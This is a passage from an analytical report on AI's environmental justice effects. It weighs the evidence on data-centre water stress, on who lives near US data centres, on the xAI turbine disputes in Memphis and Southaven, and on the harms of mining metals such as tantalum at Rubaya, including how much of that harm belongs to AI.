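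A count based on drought happens to give nearly the same fraction. The Guardian found that 517 of 809 planned American data centres are in areas that had a drought in the past year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones*. That count reflects recent weather, whereas water stress is a long-run average.

### Counting some litres more than others

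Some routing studies weight litres by local water stress, which means deciding how much more a litre counts in a dry place. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* shows how much this decision affects the results. It put the weighted footprint of a request at Horinger at about twelve times that at Nusajaya. The researchers compared nine real data-centre campuses in five countries, but assigned requests to them only on paper. They asked five small AI models, all running on the same type of chip, to look for mental-health misinformation in the transcripts of 654 videos, and measured the energy each request used.

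They estimated the water for each request at 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, wherever the campus was, and then weighted it:

weighted water = estimated water × (1 + 2 × stress score)

The stress score runs from 0 to 5, so the weight runs from 1 to 11. The campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia has a score of 0, and Huawei's campus at Horinger in China has a score of 5:

- Nusajaya: 0.098 millilitres × 1 = 0.098
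- Horinger: 0.105 millilitres × 11 = 1.155

The weighted figures differ by a factor of 11.8, but estimated water use differs by only 7 per cent. Even that smaller difference depends on which requests each campus happened to receive. The researchers acknowledge that the weighted gap is "an inevitable consequence of the weighting function".

The number 2 in the formula is also a choice. Replacing it with 1 would give Horinger a weight of 6 and reduce the gap to about 6.4, while replacing it with 4 would give a weight of 21 and a gap of about 22. The formula can rank the campuses, but it can't show that a request in Horinger does twelve times as much harm as one in Nusajaya. When the team tested a routing rule that favoured low-stress campuses, weighted water fell by about 65 per cent, but the estimated volume of water didn't change.

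The study also leaves out differences in cooling, because it uses the same 1.8 litres everywhere. A company that built a dry-cooled data centre in a dry region would get no credit for the water it saved.

Stress scores can also mislead because they describe rivers and aquifers, while people get their water from utilities. Akinade and colleagues cite an estimate that a standard 250-megawatt data centre would take 43 per cent of the river water available in a drought at Phoenix, and almost none of it at The Dalles in Oregon. But The Dalles needs a bigger reservoir to supply more data centres, and expanding it requires federal approval. Phoenix brings in water from hundreds of miles away. A score based on local rivers therefore understates the risk of a supply shortage in The Dalles and overstates it in Phoenix.

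### The thousandfold error

Masley found a well-known error in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which overstated the water use of Google's proposed data centre in Cerrillos by a factor of a thousand because of a mix-up between litres and cubic metres. WIRED reports that Hao publicly acknowledged the error and thanked Masley.

A rough calculation would have revealed the book's error. The data centre would have used up to 14.6 million litres of water a day. If that were a thousand times what the district used, as the book said, the district's 88,000 people would have shared 14,600 litres a day, or about a sixth of a litre each.

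The corrected figure, 73 per cent of the city's total by Masley's calculation, is still large. WIRED describes the request as more than 100 per cent of what residents consume. Both figures could be right if the city's total includes water used by businesses.

Masley often objects when journalists report the most water a data centre is allowed to use as if it were what the centre will use. This objection is fair for annual totals, since a site allowed 14.6 million litres a day may need that much for only a few weeks. But it doesn't apply to capacity, because a utility that has promised 14.6 million litres a day must be able to deliver it whenever the site needs it.

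### Evidence from outside the United States

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States. Elsewhere, researchers know more about where data centres are than about how much water they use. Akinade and colleagues cite estimates that 43 per cent of the world's data centres are in areas of high water stress, and that 72 per cent of China's data-centre capacity is in regions where water is scarce. GIJN reports that Bloomberg found that China and India have a larger share of their data centres in drier areas than the United States does.

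*When AI Meets Water Scarcity*, by the financial data company MSCI, examined about 14,000 sites worldwide and found that one in four may have more frequent days of water scarcity by 2050, especially in Chile, Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and Australia. This is mainly a forecast about climate and demand, so it describes a risk to data centres as much as a harm they cause.

Evidence about utilities is limited. Thames Water, Britain's largest water utility, has reportedly discussed restricting data centres' water use in the hottest periods. In Ireland, data centres mainly strain the electricity supply. They took 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and any effect on water is mostly at the power plants. The evidence for or against harm is weakest in the places where critics most fear injustice. Disputes in Uruguay, Mexico and Chile have produced figures for planned or permitted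 water use, but little record of how much data centres actually drew or how other users were affected.

### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is each data centre's water use on its peak day, which both Han and colleagues and the Water Foundation want companies to report. Most companies publish only annual totals, often for all their sites together, and even those can be hard to get. The city of The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, and Gioino reports that Google paid for the lawsuit. Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, about a quarter of the city's water, according to the figures eventually released.

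A data centre's peak water use is a poor guide to local harm unless it is compared with the utility's spare capacity on the same day and the condition of the river or aquifer that supplies the utility. Akinade and colleagues found no dataset that combines these data. Regulators also tend to assess data centres one at a time, even where several share a water source.

With such data, researchers could match each utility that supplies a data centre with a similar one that doesn't, then compare household bills, water pressure and hot-weather restrictions before and after the data centre opened. They would also need to know who paid for any new capacity. If Masley is right, households that share a utility with a data centre should do about as well as the others, or better. If data centres are using up capacity without paying for it, those households' bills should rise faster, or they should face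 more restrictions in hot summers.

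## Who lives on and near the land AI uses?

Civil rights groups say technology companies put data centres where poor people and people of colour live. This is easier to check than most claims about water, because researchers can map most data centres and use the census to see who lives nearby. Of three recent American studies, two found more people of colour near data centres, while the largest found no general tendency to build in poorer or less white places. Two of the three studies were national, and neither found that the people living nearby were unusually poor.

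### Five thousand sites

Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, used a commercial database of 5,105 data-centre campuses, including those that companies had announced by March 2026 and plan to open by 2030. The three economists matched each site to its census tract, an area with about 4,000 residents on average, and compared those tracts with all the others:

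| Average for census tracts | Sites opened 2010–2023 | Sites opened 2024–2025 | Sites planned 2026–2030 | Other tracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $95,216 | $112,908 | $91,608 | about $85,700 |
| Share in poverty | 14% | 9% | 11% | 14% |
| Non-Hispanic white share | 50% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| People per square kilometre | 1,534 | 610 | 383 | about 2,080 |
| Rural share of residents | 8% | 22% | 41% | 22–23% |

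In every period, data centres went to tracts with higher incomes than the rest, and poverty there was never above the average for other tracts.

The economists conclude that data centres do not systematically go to less white communities, but between 2010 and 2023 they did. The tracts that received them in those years were 50 per cent white, compared with 58 per cent elsewhere, and that gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It had shrunk by 2024 and 2025, and the tracts with planned sites are slightly whiter than the rest. The data therefore support critics on the older data centres, which are most of those now running, but not on the planned ones.

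Even the older gap is small by the standards of environmental justice research. In 1987 the Commission for Racial Justice found that minorities made up twice as large a share of residents in communities with a hazardous-waste facility as in those without one. For data centres that opened by 2023, the equivalent shares are 50 and 42 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2.

The table gives every tract equal weight, regardless of how many people live there or whether it gets one data centre or twenty. The database contains about 65 planned openings a month for five years, or some 3,900 in all, in only 705 tracts. Incomes also vary widely within each column. For planned sites the standard deviation is nearly $39,000, so some of those tracts are much poorer than the average. The table also shares a problem with the 1987 study. Its census figures date from 2020, after most of the older sites opened, so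 they can't show who lived there when the companies chose the sites.

### One mile around 550 sites

Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, used an archived EPA tool to find 550 data centres that the agency regulates, then examined the neighbourhoods within one mile of each. About 4 million people live there. Compared with the national median, these neighbourhoods have disproportionately many people of colour but not disproportionately many people on low incomes.

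They also have dirtier air than the median, with more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot. Within the group, the air tends to be worst where the most people of colour live. Hampton and Nost measured all the pollution in each place, whatever its source, so the figures for a data centre beside a motorway include the motorway's exhaust. Their study shows that many data centres, often with diesel generators for backup power, operate among people who already breathe more pollution than most, but it can't show that the data centres made the air dirty.

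### Eighty-one sites in Washington state

Front and Centered, a non-profit group in Washington state, published the third study in July 2026. According to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*, the group compiled a list of 81 data centres, since the state doesn't keep one, and plotted them on the state's environmental health map. The map gives each census tract a score that combines pollution with information about residents, including race and poverty. More than half of the data centres were in the tracts with the highest proportions of people of colour, and nearly half were in tracts with a health score of 7 or above.

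Data centres scattered at random would produce almost the same health figure, because the map ranks tracts from 1 to 10 in groups of equal size and about 40 per cent of all tracts in the state therefore score 7 or above. The significance of the figure on race also depends on where the group drew the line for "highest". Finding half of the sites in those tracts would be a large excess if "highest" meant the top tenth, but a small one if it meant the top 40 per cent.

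| | Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues | Hampton and Nost | Front and Centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5,105 across the US, existing and planned | 550 across the US, regulated by the EPA | 81 in Washington state |
| Who counts as near | Residents of the same tract | Residents within one mile | Residents of the same tract |
| Compared with | The average of other tracts | The national and state medians | The ranking of the state's tracts |
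| Race | Less white until 2023, but not in the plans | More people of colour | More than half of sites in the tracts with most people of colour |
| Income | Higher than elsewhere | Not unusually low | Part of a combined health score |

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably arises because most data centres are in cities. According to Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, 87 per cent of those now operating are in urban areas. American cities are less white than the countryside, so almost anything companies build mainly in cities will have more people of colour nearby than the national median. When Hampton and Nost compared each place with its own state instead of the whole country, the racial gap in air pollution narrowed.

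None of the three studies compares data centres with warehouses or offices in the same city, which would be a better test of whether developers favour minority neighbourhoods. The 1987 study did control for urbanisation, and race still predicted where the waste facilities were. Diesel exhaust affects a family whether or not its neighbourhood is typical of the city. But if the pattern arises because data centres are built in cities, a rule against discrimination in siting would change little, while a rule about generators would help everyone nearby.

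Distance from the data centre also matters, and tracts vary widely in size. An urban tract of 4,000 people may cover about one square mile, while a circle with a one-mile radius covers about three, so the tract method can miss people across the street from a data centre. A rural tract may cover hundreds of square kilometres, and the method then includes people who live too far away to hear or smell the data centre.

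The choice between an average and a median can also change the answer. Suppose people of colour make up 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of residents in five neighbourhoods. The average is 42 per cent and the median is 30. If a data centre is in a neighbourhood where the share is 40 per cent, a researcher using the median could report that people of colour are overrepresented nearby, while one using the average could report that they are underrepresented. The distribution across US neighbourhoods is skewed in the same way, because people of colour are concentrated in a minority of them.

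Finally, the samples differ. Hampton and Nost's 550 sites are, by their own count, a little under a tenth of American data centres, and they include only sites that the EPA already regulates. The Washington result may reflect that state's geography. Data-centre companies went to central and eastern Washington for cheap electricity from dams, including to Grant County, where 45 per cent of residents are Hispanic. The search for cheap power is enough to explain why they chose the county, but it does not make the effects on residents fair.

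The three studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. People of colour make up a moderately larger share of the population near existing data centres than of the country as a whole. Neither national study supports the claim that data centres tend to be built in poor places, although some are.

### Does location matter for pollution?

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also examined why data centres' pollution is growing. Either data centres use more electricity, which is the scale effect, or more of them operate in regions where power plants are dirtier, which is the location effect. (The economists call it composition.) The calculation splits the change in emissions into two parts:

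- scale = average emissions per unit of energy × growth in energy use
- location = average energy use × change in emissions per unit of energy

Suppose data centres use 100 million megawatt-hours a year, half in a region that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and half in one that emits 0.7. They emit 55 million tonnes, or 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Later they use 1,000 million megawatt-hours, with 60 per cent in the dirtier region. Emissions are now 580 million tonnes, or 0.58 per megawatt-hour. The increase of 525 million tonnes splits like this:

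- scale: 0.565 × 900 million = 508.5 million tonnes
- location: 550 million × 0.03 = 16.5 million tonnes

Location accounts for about 3 per cent of the growth. The economists found almost the same split in the real plans for 2024 to 2030, with scale accounting for 97 per cent of the growth in carbon emissions and location for 3 per cent. Location accounted for 2.5 per cent of the growth in health and other damage from local air pollution. Between 2010 and 2025, data centres shifted towards cleaner regions, which made carbon emissions about 4 per cent lower, and local pollution damage 12 per cent lower, than if they had kept to their old pattern.

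The projected growth is an upper bound. If companies built everything they have announced, data centres' carbon emissions would rise 61-fold in six years and their electricity use would reach 2,086 terawatt-hours, more than three times McKinsey's forecast for 2030. The economists don't expect this, but the split between scale and location would stay about the same if companies built only a representative sample of the sites.

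The economists conclude that steering data centres to better places would do little to reduce the national total, but their calculation doesn't show this. The 3 per cent reflects only companies' current plans for where to build, so it doesn't measure how much better locations could achieve. In the example, moving all the computing to the cleaner region would cut emissions from 580 million tonnes to 400 million, or by 31 per cent. The possible gains are larger for local air pollution. By the economists' figures, an extra megawatt-hour does $3.76 of damage in the cleanest of 13 American electricity regions and $17.06 in the dirtiest, so the same data centre could do four and a half times as much harm in the dirtiest region.

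The economists are right that no choice of location could offset growth this large. Even with all the computing in the cleaner region, emissions in the example would be seven times their starting level. But the split concerns only the national total. It would be the same if all the pollution fell on one poor town, and the economists acknowledge that their estimates don't show who receives the damage.

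### The move to the countryside

The biggest change in the table is in population density. Tracts with planned sites have a quarter as many people per square kilometre as tracts where data centres opened between 2010 and 2023. Pew Research Center found the same shift in a different database. Two thirds of the more than 1,500 data centres in development in February 2026 were in rural areas, and 39 per cent were in counties that had no data centre yet.

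Rural sites have fewer neighbours. Thirty-eight per cent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data centre. Planned data centres would increase the total by half but bring only another 4 per cent of Americans within that distance, which is good news if the aim is to expose as few people as possible.

Rural tracts aren't necessarily poor, either. Across American tracts, income rises as density falls from the inner city to the suburbs, peaks at around 500 people per square kilometre, and then falls towards open country. Data centres that opened in 2024 and 2025 were in tracts near that peak density, which helps to explain the very high incomes in that column. The planned ones are in slightly less dense tracts, and by 2029 they would be going to tracts with about the same income as the rest of the country. If developers keep moving outwards, the finding that data centres go to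 richer places may not last.

The economists' main worry about this shift is that small places will negotiate badly. They argue that legal expertise, planning staff and experience of dealing with large companies probably increase with population, so data centres are heading for the communities least equipped to get good terms. They didn't count planning staff, so this is conjecture, but there are good reasons to believe it. Checking a developer's claims about water, noise and power takes roughly the same work in a county of 10,000 people as in one of a million, but the small county has far fewer taxpayers to pay for it. Data centres opening from 2024 onwards also average about 100 megawatts, five times as much as those from 2010 to 2023, and officials in a county without a data centre may never have seen a contract for a project that large.

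A small county can hire consultants and make the developer pay for them. State agencies also handle some permits, though that doesn't always help. In Washington, local governments control zoning and building, while state agencies oversee water, energy and air. Jamie Hearn of Front and Centered told Inside Climate News that this "really piecemeal" process makes it hard to see how the parts relate.

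Injustice can lie in the terms of a deal as well as in who lives nearby. A farming county can be white, have average incomes and still sign away its water for too little because nobody on the council knew what to ask for. A study of its residents' race and income would miss this. Some places have both problems. In Colleton County, South Carolina, developers have proposed a data-centre complex the size of 1,200 football fields. Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026) reports that 23 per cent of the county's residents are poor and 41 per cent are Black or Latino, and that the developers came there after failing to build a similar complex in a whiter and richer area.

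### Memphis and Southaven

The xAI dispute in Memphis shows how much local conditions can differ from a national average. In 2024 xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its first large data centre, Colossus, in an empty factory in the south-west of the city. Boxtown, a few miles away, is 90 per cent Black and has a median household income of $37,000, less than half the average in the economists' table. The area already had a toxic site on the federal Superfund clean-up list. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which represents opponents of the project, says cancer risks in South Memphis neighbourhoods are four times the national average.

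The company could have chosen the site without considering race. It was in a hurry, and converting a vacant factory is faster than building a new data centre. Vacant factories tend to be in old industrial districts, and in Memphis the people living around those districts are mostly Black.

The local grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in more than 30 temporary gas turbines. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent ones. The NAACP appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one after a seven-hour hearing, the Tri-State Defender reported. The company told the television station WREG that it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines at the site and was running only those the permit allows.

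Chow's investigation for Time, *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (2025), drew on a study the magazine had commissioned from researchers at the University of Tennessee. They found that the peak nitrogen dioxide level in the area rose by 79 per cent after the data centre began operating. This is evidence of short bursts of pollution, not of a similar rise in the average, and the district has so much industry that it is hard to separate one source from another.

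The legal fight has since moved to Colossus 2, a second, larger data centre in the Whitehaven district of Memphis. Its main power plant is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would not need air permits, because they were on trailers and would each stay less than a year. The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce it in court.

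The plant kept growing after the NAACP's complaint, which counted at least 27 turbines in April. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number without federal permits at 59, based on messages between regulators and the company's representatives. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that state regulators counted 69 temporary turbines that month, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, which would be enough to power more than 1.4 million homes.

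In June the Justice Department sided with the company and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that closing the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused on 19 October. According to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the NAACP, the government may join the case but may not end it on its own. Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reported on 24 October that the department had also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case on its own.

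On 30 October Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, which may count in the company's favour when the court considers penalties, which could reach $124,426 a day for each violation. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, reports that the court also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue. The court has not yet decided whether the company must pay penalties or install pollution controls. Separately, the NAACP and two other groups have appealed against a state permit for 41 turbines at Southaven.

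The plaintiffs' lawyers say the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make it one of the country's largest sources. That figure is the turbines' potential emissions, so actual emissions may be lower.

About 94 per cent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black, according to *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026). That figure excludes residents of Mississippi, where the turbines are. Residents of Colonial Hills, a mixed-income neighbourhood in Southaven, compare the noise to jet engines. One of them, Taylor Logsdon, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper, and she doesn't think they could afford to move.

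None of this would show up in the national studies. If one of the tracts where a data centre opened in 2024 or 2025 were 5 per cent white instead of 55 per cent, the average white share across those tracts would fall by only about a third of a percentage point. The economists also estimated pollution from regional power grids, so their figures don't include the exhaust from a company's own turbines. Hampton and Nost chose sites that already had environmental permits, and point out that Colossus was different. They also warn that a national analysis can hide communities that suffer real harm.

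So Memphis doesn't refute the finding that data centres generally avoid poor places, and that finding is no defence of what happened in Memphis.

### The land that supplies the power

Colossus 2 also shows that a data centre and its power source can have different neighbours, in this case in different states. The three siting studies looked only at who lives near the data centres, and Masley's comparison with farmland covers only data-centre sites. But most of AI's land footprint is in the power plants, reservoirs and fuel supplies that Aczel and colleagues counted.

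A landowner on the route of a pipeline or power line may live many miles from the data centre it serves, and would not count as the data centre's neighbour in any of the three studies. In Grant County, Washington, data centres use 37 per cent of the county's energy, and local dams can no longer meet demand. The county is expanding its transmission network, and residents say they are losing land to the expansion. The Colleton County plan includes a new gas plant and a pipeline.

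UCLA's *Pollution from unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) cites a 2022 study in Nature Energy by Lara Cushing and colleagues, which linked the location of fossil-fuel power plants in American cities to redlining, the 1930s practice of marking certain neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as too risky for mortgages. Redlined neighbourhoods were more likely to have such plants upwind. When a new data centre makes an old plant run for longer, the people already living beside it are exposed to the extra pollution.

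The people who breathe the pollution from powering data centres are difficult to identify. Grid operators meet extra demand from whichever plants have spare capacity at that hour, and the exhaust can drift for hundreds of miles. A proper test would have to trace each data centre's electricity to particular plants, and their exhaust to the people who breathe it. Until someone does this, it remains possible that data centres' neighbours are richer than average while poorer people elsewhere breathe most of the pollution.

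## How much of the harm from mining belongs to AI?

The people harmed by mining for AI are even harder to identify than those who breathe the exhaust from its power plants. A server contains metals from several continents, and nearly all of those metals have many other buyers. A critic who blames AI for a poisoned river or a collapsed pit has to show how the mine harmed people and how much of that harm is due to AI's demand for metals.

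### What is in a server

Manufacturers keep the designs of AI servers secret, so nobody outside can list exactly what they contain. Schön and colleagues use estimates for a standard server instead. It weighs about 15.8 kilograms, of which 12.3 are iron and related metals. These are the other main metals:

| Metal | Grams per server | Use | Major sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 1,420 | Casing, heat sinks | Bauxite from Guinea and Australia |
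| Copper | 1,000 | Wiring, circuit boards, heat sinks | Chile, Congo, Peru |
| Tin | 60 | Solder | China, Indonesia |
| Tungsten | 10 | Connections inside chips | China |
| Rare earths | 0.7–5 | Hard-disk magnets | China |
| Gold | 1.2 | Connectors, circuit boards | Every inhabited continent |
| Tantalum | 0.3 | Capacitors, which steady the power supply | Congo, Rwanda, Brazil |

An AI server needs more metal than a standard one. Its chips run hotter, so manufacturers cool them with liquid flowing through copper or aluminium plates. It draws more current, which requires thicker copper conductors. The pumps and fans often contain rare-earth magnets. Schön and colleagues conclude that AI servers use notably more copper, aluminium and rare earths, but they can't say how much more.

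The weight of a mineral used in servers does not reliably show how much harm its mining causes. A tonne of tantalum would be enough for 3.3 million standard servers, yet tantalum comes from some of the most dangerous mines in the world.

### How researchers weigh scarce metals

A life-cycle assessment adds up a product's environmental effects, starting with the extraction of its raw materials. To combine many metals into one number, researchers weight each by its scarcity relative to antimony, a metal chosen as the standard:

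metal depletion = sum of (mass of each metal × its scarcity factor)

In the usual method, a metal's scarcity factor is its yearly extraction divided by the square of its reserves, relative to the same figure for antimony. If miners extract a metal as fast as antimony but the ground holds only a tenth as much of it, its factor is 100, so one gram counts as 100 grams of antimony.

In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) applied this method to 174 models of Nvidia graphics card (a board carrying a GPU and its memory) released between 2013 and 2024. They found that the carbon emitted in making one card rose from around 50 kilograms to around 200, while metal depletion stayed almost flat at about 6 grams of antimony equivalent per card.

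The flat line mostly results from an assumption, though. The researchers calculated each card's metal depletion by adding figures for the area of the GPU, the amount of memory, and a constant for everything else, such as the circuit board and heat sink. For the A100, released in 2020, the constant is 6.05 grams, while the GPU and memory together add less than a hundredth of a gram. Since every card gets the same constant, the total could hardly change from one generation to the next. Separate estimates by the French environment agency ADEME for six cards range from 2.5 to 6 grams and also show no steady rise, but six cards are too few to establish a trend.

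The trend in the total is much clearer, because Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from about 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million a quarter by the end of 2024. Morand and colleagues estimate the metal depletion from cards sold in the year to September 2024 at 18.7 tonnes of antimony equivalent, which is about 3 million cards at 6 grams each.

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) studied 234 AI models and found that metal depletion per model also grew exponentially between 2012 and 2025, because developers used more graphics cards. They estimated how many hours of graphics-card time each model took to train, and used that to calculate its share of the impact of making the hardware. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the estimate is about 300 kilograms of antimony equivalent, of which only about 3 kilograms comes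 from generating the electricity. Clean power can therefore cut a model's carbon footprint but barely reduces its metal depletion.

These studies measure scarcity rather than harm to the people who live near mines. In them, a gram of gold counts the same whether it comes from a well-run mine or from a riverbed where miners use mercury. Morand and colleagues left out water use and toxicity because there are no good open data on them.

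### Data centres' share of world demand

The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) has the best public estimates of AI's demand for metals. What new data centres will need in 2030 is equal to up to 2 per cent of 2024 world demand for copper and for silicon, over 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium. These figures cover all new data centres, whether or not they run AI.

For copper, the IEA also gives a weight of 512,000 tonnes. If that is 2 per cent of world demand, the total is:

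512,000 ÷ 0.02 = 25.6 million tonnes

The 512,000 tonnes would be 1.9 per cent of the world's refined copper use in 2024, which is usually given as about 27 million tonnes, so this estimate is consistent with other statistics. At 1 kilogram each, that would be enough copper for 512 million standard servers, many times what the world buys in a year. Most of the copper must be in the cables, switchgear and cooling equipment around the servers, so a study of graphics cards alone does not count it.

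The shares may already be too low. In April 2025 the IEA expected global investment in data centres to pass $800 billion a year before 2030. Argus, which covers commodity markets, reported that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together planned up to $520 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. Some of that money will go on other things, and servers have become more expensive, but companies seem to be building faster than the agency assumed.

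Even if the copper share doubled, more than 95% of copper demand would come from other uses. In its 2026 outlook, the IEA still names energy technologies, including electric vehicles, batteries and power grids, as the main reason demand for lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths will grow.

### What mines do to their neighbours

*Critical Minerals, Water Insecurity and Injustice* (Nunbogu, Farsi and colleagues, 2026), from the United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), reviews the damage from mining. The figures in the institute's press release, *Rush for Critical Minerals Echoes Oil Extraction Injustice*, are alarming, though some are much stronger evidence than others.

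Producing a tonne of rare earths leaves about 2,000 tonnes of toxic waste. At that rate, producing the 5 grams in a standard server with many hard disks leaves 10 kilograms of waste, nearly two thirds of the server's weight. About 70 per cent of the world's rare-earth waste in 2024 was in China.

The institute estimates that lithium production used 456 billion litres of water in 2024, enough for the household needs of 62 million people in sub-Saharan Africa. It multiplied world output by 1.9 million litres a tonne. But Australian mines dig lithium out of rock, while those in the Atacama extract it from brine, so one rate can't describe both. The comparison with household water is also misleading, because the brine is undrinkable.

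The local evidence is better. Between 1990 and 2015, the water table fell by up to nine metres in parts of the Atacama with brine wells. According to the press release, lithium mining alone takes up to 65 per cent of the region's water, but Nunbogu and Madani (2026) attribute that share to mining in general in their article, *The AI boom is built on the backs of the world's poorest*. The difference matters because northern Chile also has huge copper mines.

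In Congo, 72 per cent of people surveyed near mining sites reported skin diseases, and 56 per cent of women and girls reported gynaecological problems. Without a similar survey of people living far from any mine, these numbers can't show how much illness the mines cause. Poor sanitation is another possible cause, since 64 per cent of Congolese people lack even basic drinking water. Nunbogu and Madani report a more persuasive comparison, in which maternity wards close to mines in southern Congo recorded significantly more birth defects than wards farther away. Researchers have also found more cobalt in umbilical cord blood than in the mothers' blood, so the metal reaches babies before birth.

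Nunbogu and Madani also point out that lung cancer is nearly three times as common in Antofagasta, the region that includes the Atacama lithium mines, as in Chile as a whole. Mining may contribute, but people in the city of Antofagasta drank water with high levels of natural arsenic from 1958 to 1970, and epidemiologists blame the arsenic for many of the cancers.

The evidence shows that mining does serious harm in several of these places. The link to AI is weak, despite the title of Nunbogu and Madani's article. Most of their examples concern the battery metals lithium and cobalt, and copper, of which data centres use a small share.

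### Two disasters at Rubaya

Tantalum has a closer connection to AI hardware. About 15 per cent of the world's supply of its ore, coltan, comes from mines around Rubaya, a town in eastern Congo. M23, a rebel group backed by Rwanda, has controlled the mines since spring 2024. Reuters' *Over 200 Killed in Coltan Mine Collapse in Eastern Congo* (2026) reports that people dig there by hand for a few dollars a day. As many as 500 may work in a single pit. A former miner said in WYSU's *Mine collapses in eastern Congo, leaving at least 200 dead* (2026) that the tunnels run side by side without proper supports, so one collapse can affect many pits.

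On 28 January 2026, after heavy rain, part of a hillside collapsed at the Rubaya coltan mine. DW reported a second slide the next day. A spokesman for the rebel-appointed governor said more than 200 people had died, including children and market women. One of the governor's advisers said at least 227 had died, according to Nation Thailand's *Rubaya coltan mine collapse in eastern Congo kills more than 200* (2026). Local civil society groups counted at least 300 dead and about 100 missing, according to Le Soft International's *Plus de 300 morts à Rubaya* (2026).

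The governor ordered a temporary halt to digging, but people were back in the pits within weeks. After another collapse on 3 March, Congo's mines ministry announced more than 200 deaths, including 70 children, according to AFP's *DR Congo mine landslide death toll tops 200* (2026). The rebels disputed this, and one senior rebel official told Reuters that five or six people had died in a landslide, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Landslide kills over 200 at Congolese mine* (2026). Another, Fanny Kaj, told the Associated Press that "there was no landslide; there were bombings" and that five people had died.

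AFP could not confirm the ministry's toll, and the government had an obvious motive to make the rebels look bad. But Ibrahim Taluseke, a miner, said he had helped recover more than 200 bodies. He also said the pit owners did not want people to know the exact number, according to The Deep Dive's *DRC Coltan Mine Collapse Kills 200, Cause Debated*. His account and the similar disaster in January make the rebels' figure hard to believe.

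Smaller accidents continued. CFDD-RDC, a Congolese women's organisation, recorded dozens of deaths among diggers between May and September, according to allAfrica's *L'ONG CFDD-RDC alerte sur des violations des droits humains* (2026).

We cannot simply attribute these deaths to AI. Manufacturers also use tantalum in phones, ordinary computers, aircraft engines and gas turbines, though some of those turbines power data centres, so AI may use some tantalum that way too. Smugglers take Rubaya's ore to Rwanda, where exporters sell it through intermediaries, so nobody can tell which servers contain it. The total amount that AI uses is also unknown. American companies do not report their tantalum consumption, according to *Tantalum*, a US Geological Survey summary (Friedline, 2026).

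The deaths also have local causes. Heavy rain fell on a hillside full of unsupported tunnels, and the armed group in charge was taxing the ore instead of making the mine safe. According to Le Soft International, a collapse at the same site killed hundreds of people in June 2025.

### Average and marginal attribution

There are two ways to calculate AI's part in a harm like this. Average attribution assigns AI the same share of the harm as its share of the metal. Marginal attribution compares the actual harm with the harm that would have happened if AI's demand had not grown.

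Suppose the world mines 2,000 tonnes of tantalum a year, AI uses 100 of them, and one mine produces 300 tonnes and kills 200 people a year. These numbers are illustrative, except that the mine's 15 per cent share of world production matches Rubaya's. AI uses 5 per cent of the metal, so its average share of the deaths is 10 a year.

Now suppose AI companies want another 60 tonnes a year. If deaths at the mine rise in step with its output, the marginal effect depends on where the metal comes from:

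| Source of the extra 60 tonnes | Extra tonnes from the dangerous mine | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Other buyers use less | 0 | 0 |
| Every mine in the world expands by 3 per cent | 9 | 6 |
| The dangerous mine supplies all of it | 60 | 40 |

The same growth in demand could cause no deaths or 40, so we can infer little about the harm from AI's growth from its share of use. The third case is plausible because an industrial mine takes years to expand, while more people can join those digging a hillside with hand tools within days.

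Tantalum prices suggest that AI's growth does matter. The price rose from 2,600 yuan a kilogram at the end of 2025 to 6,650 in August 2026, according to TrendForce's *Tantalum Prices Nearly Triple on AI Demand, Supply Disruptions* (2026). AI was only one reason. Disruption at African mines also raised the price, so the troubles in places like Rubaya helped cause the high price and may also have resulted from it. Aerospace companies were buying more too, as Argus' *Growth and challenges for the Ta, Nb industry* (2026) notes. The January collapse came at the start of the price rise, so the rise can't explain why so many people were in the pits that day.

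TrendForce also reports that electric vehicle makers now wait more than a year for tantalum capacitors. Some of AI's extra supply may therefore come from capacitors that car makers would otherwise have bought, as in the first row of the table, and so require no extra mining.

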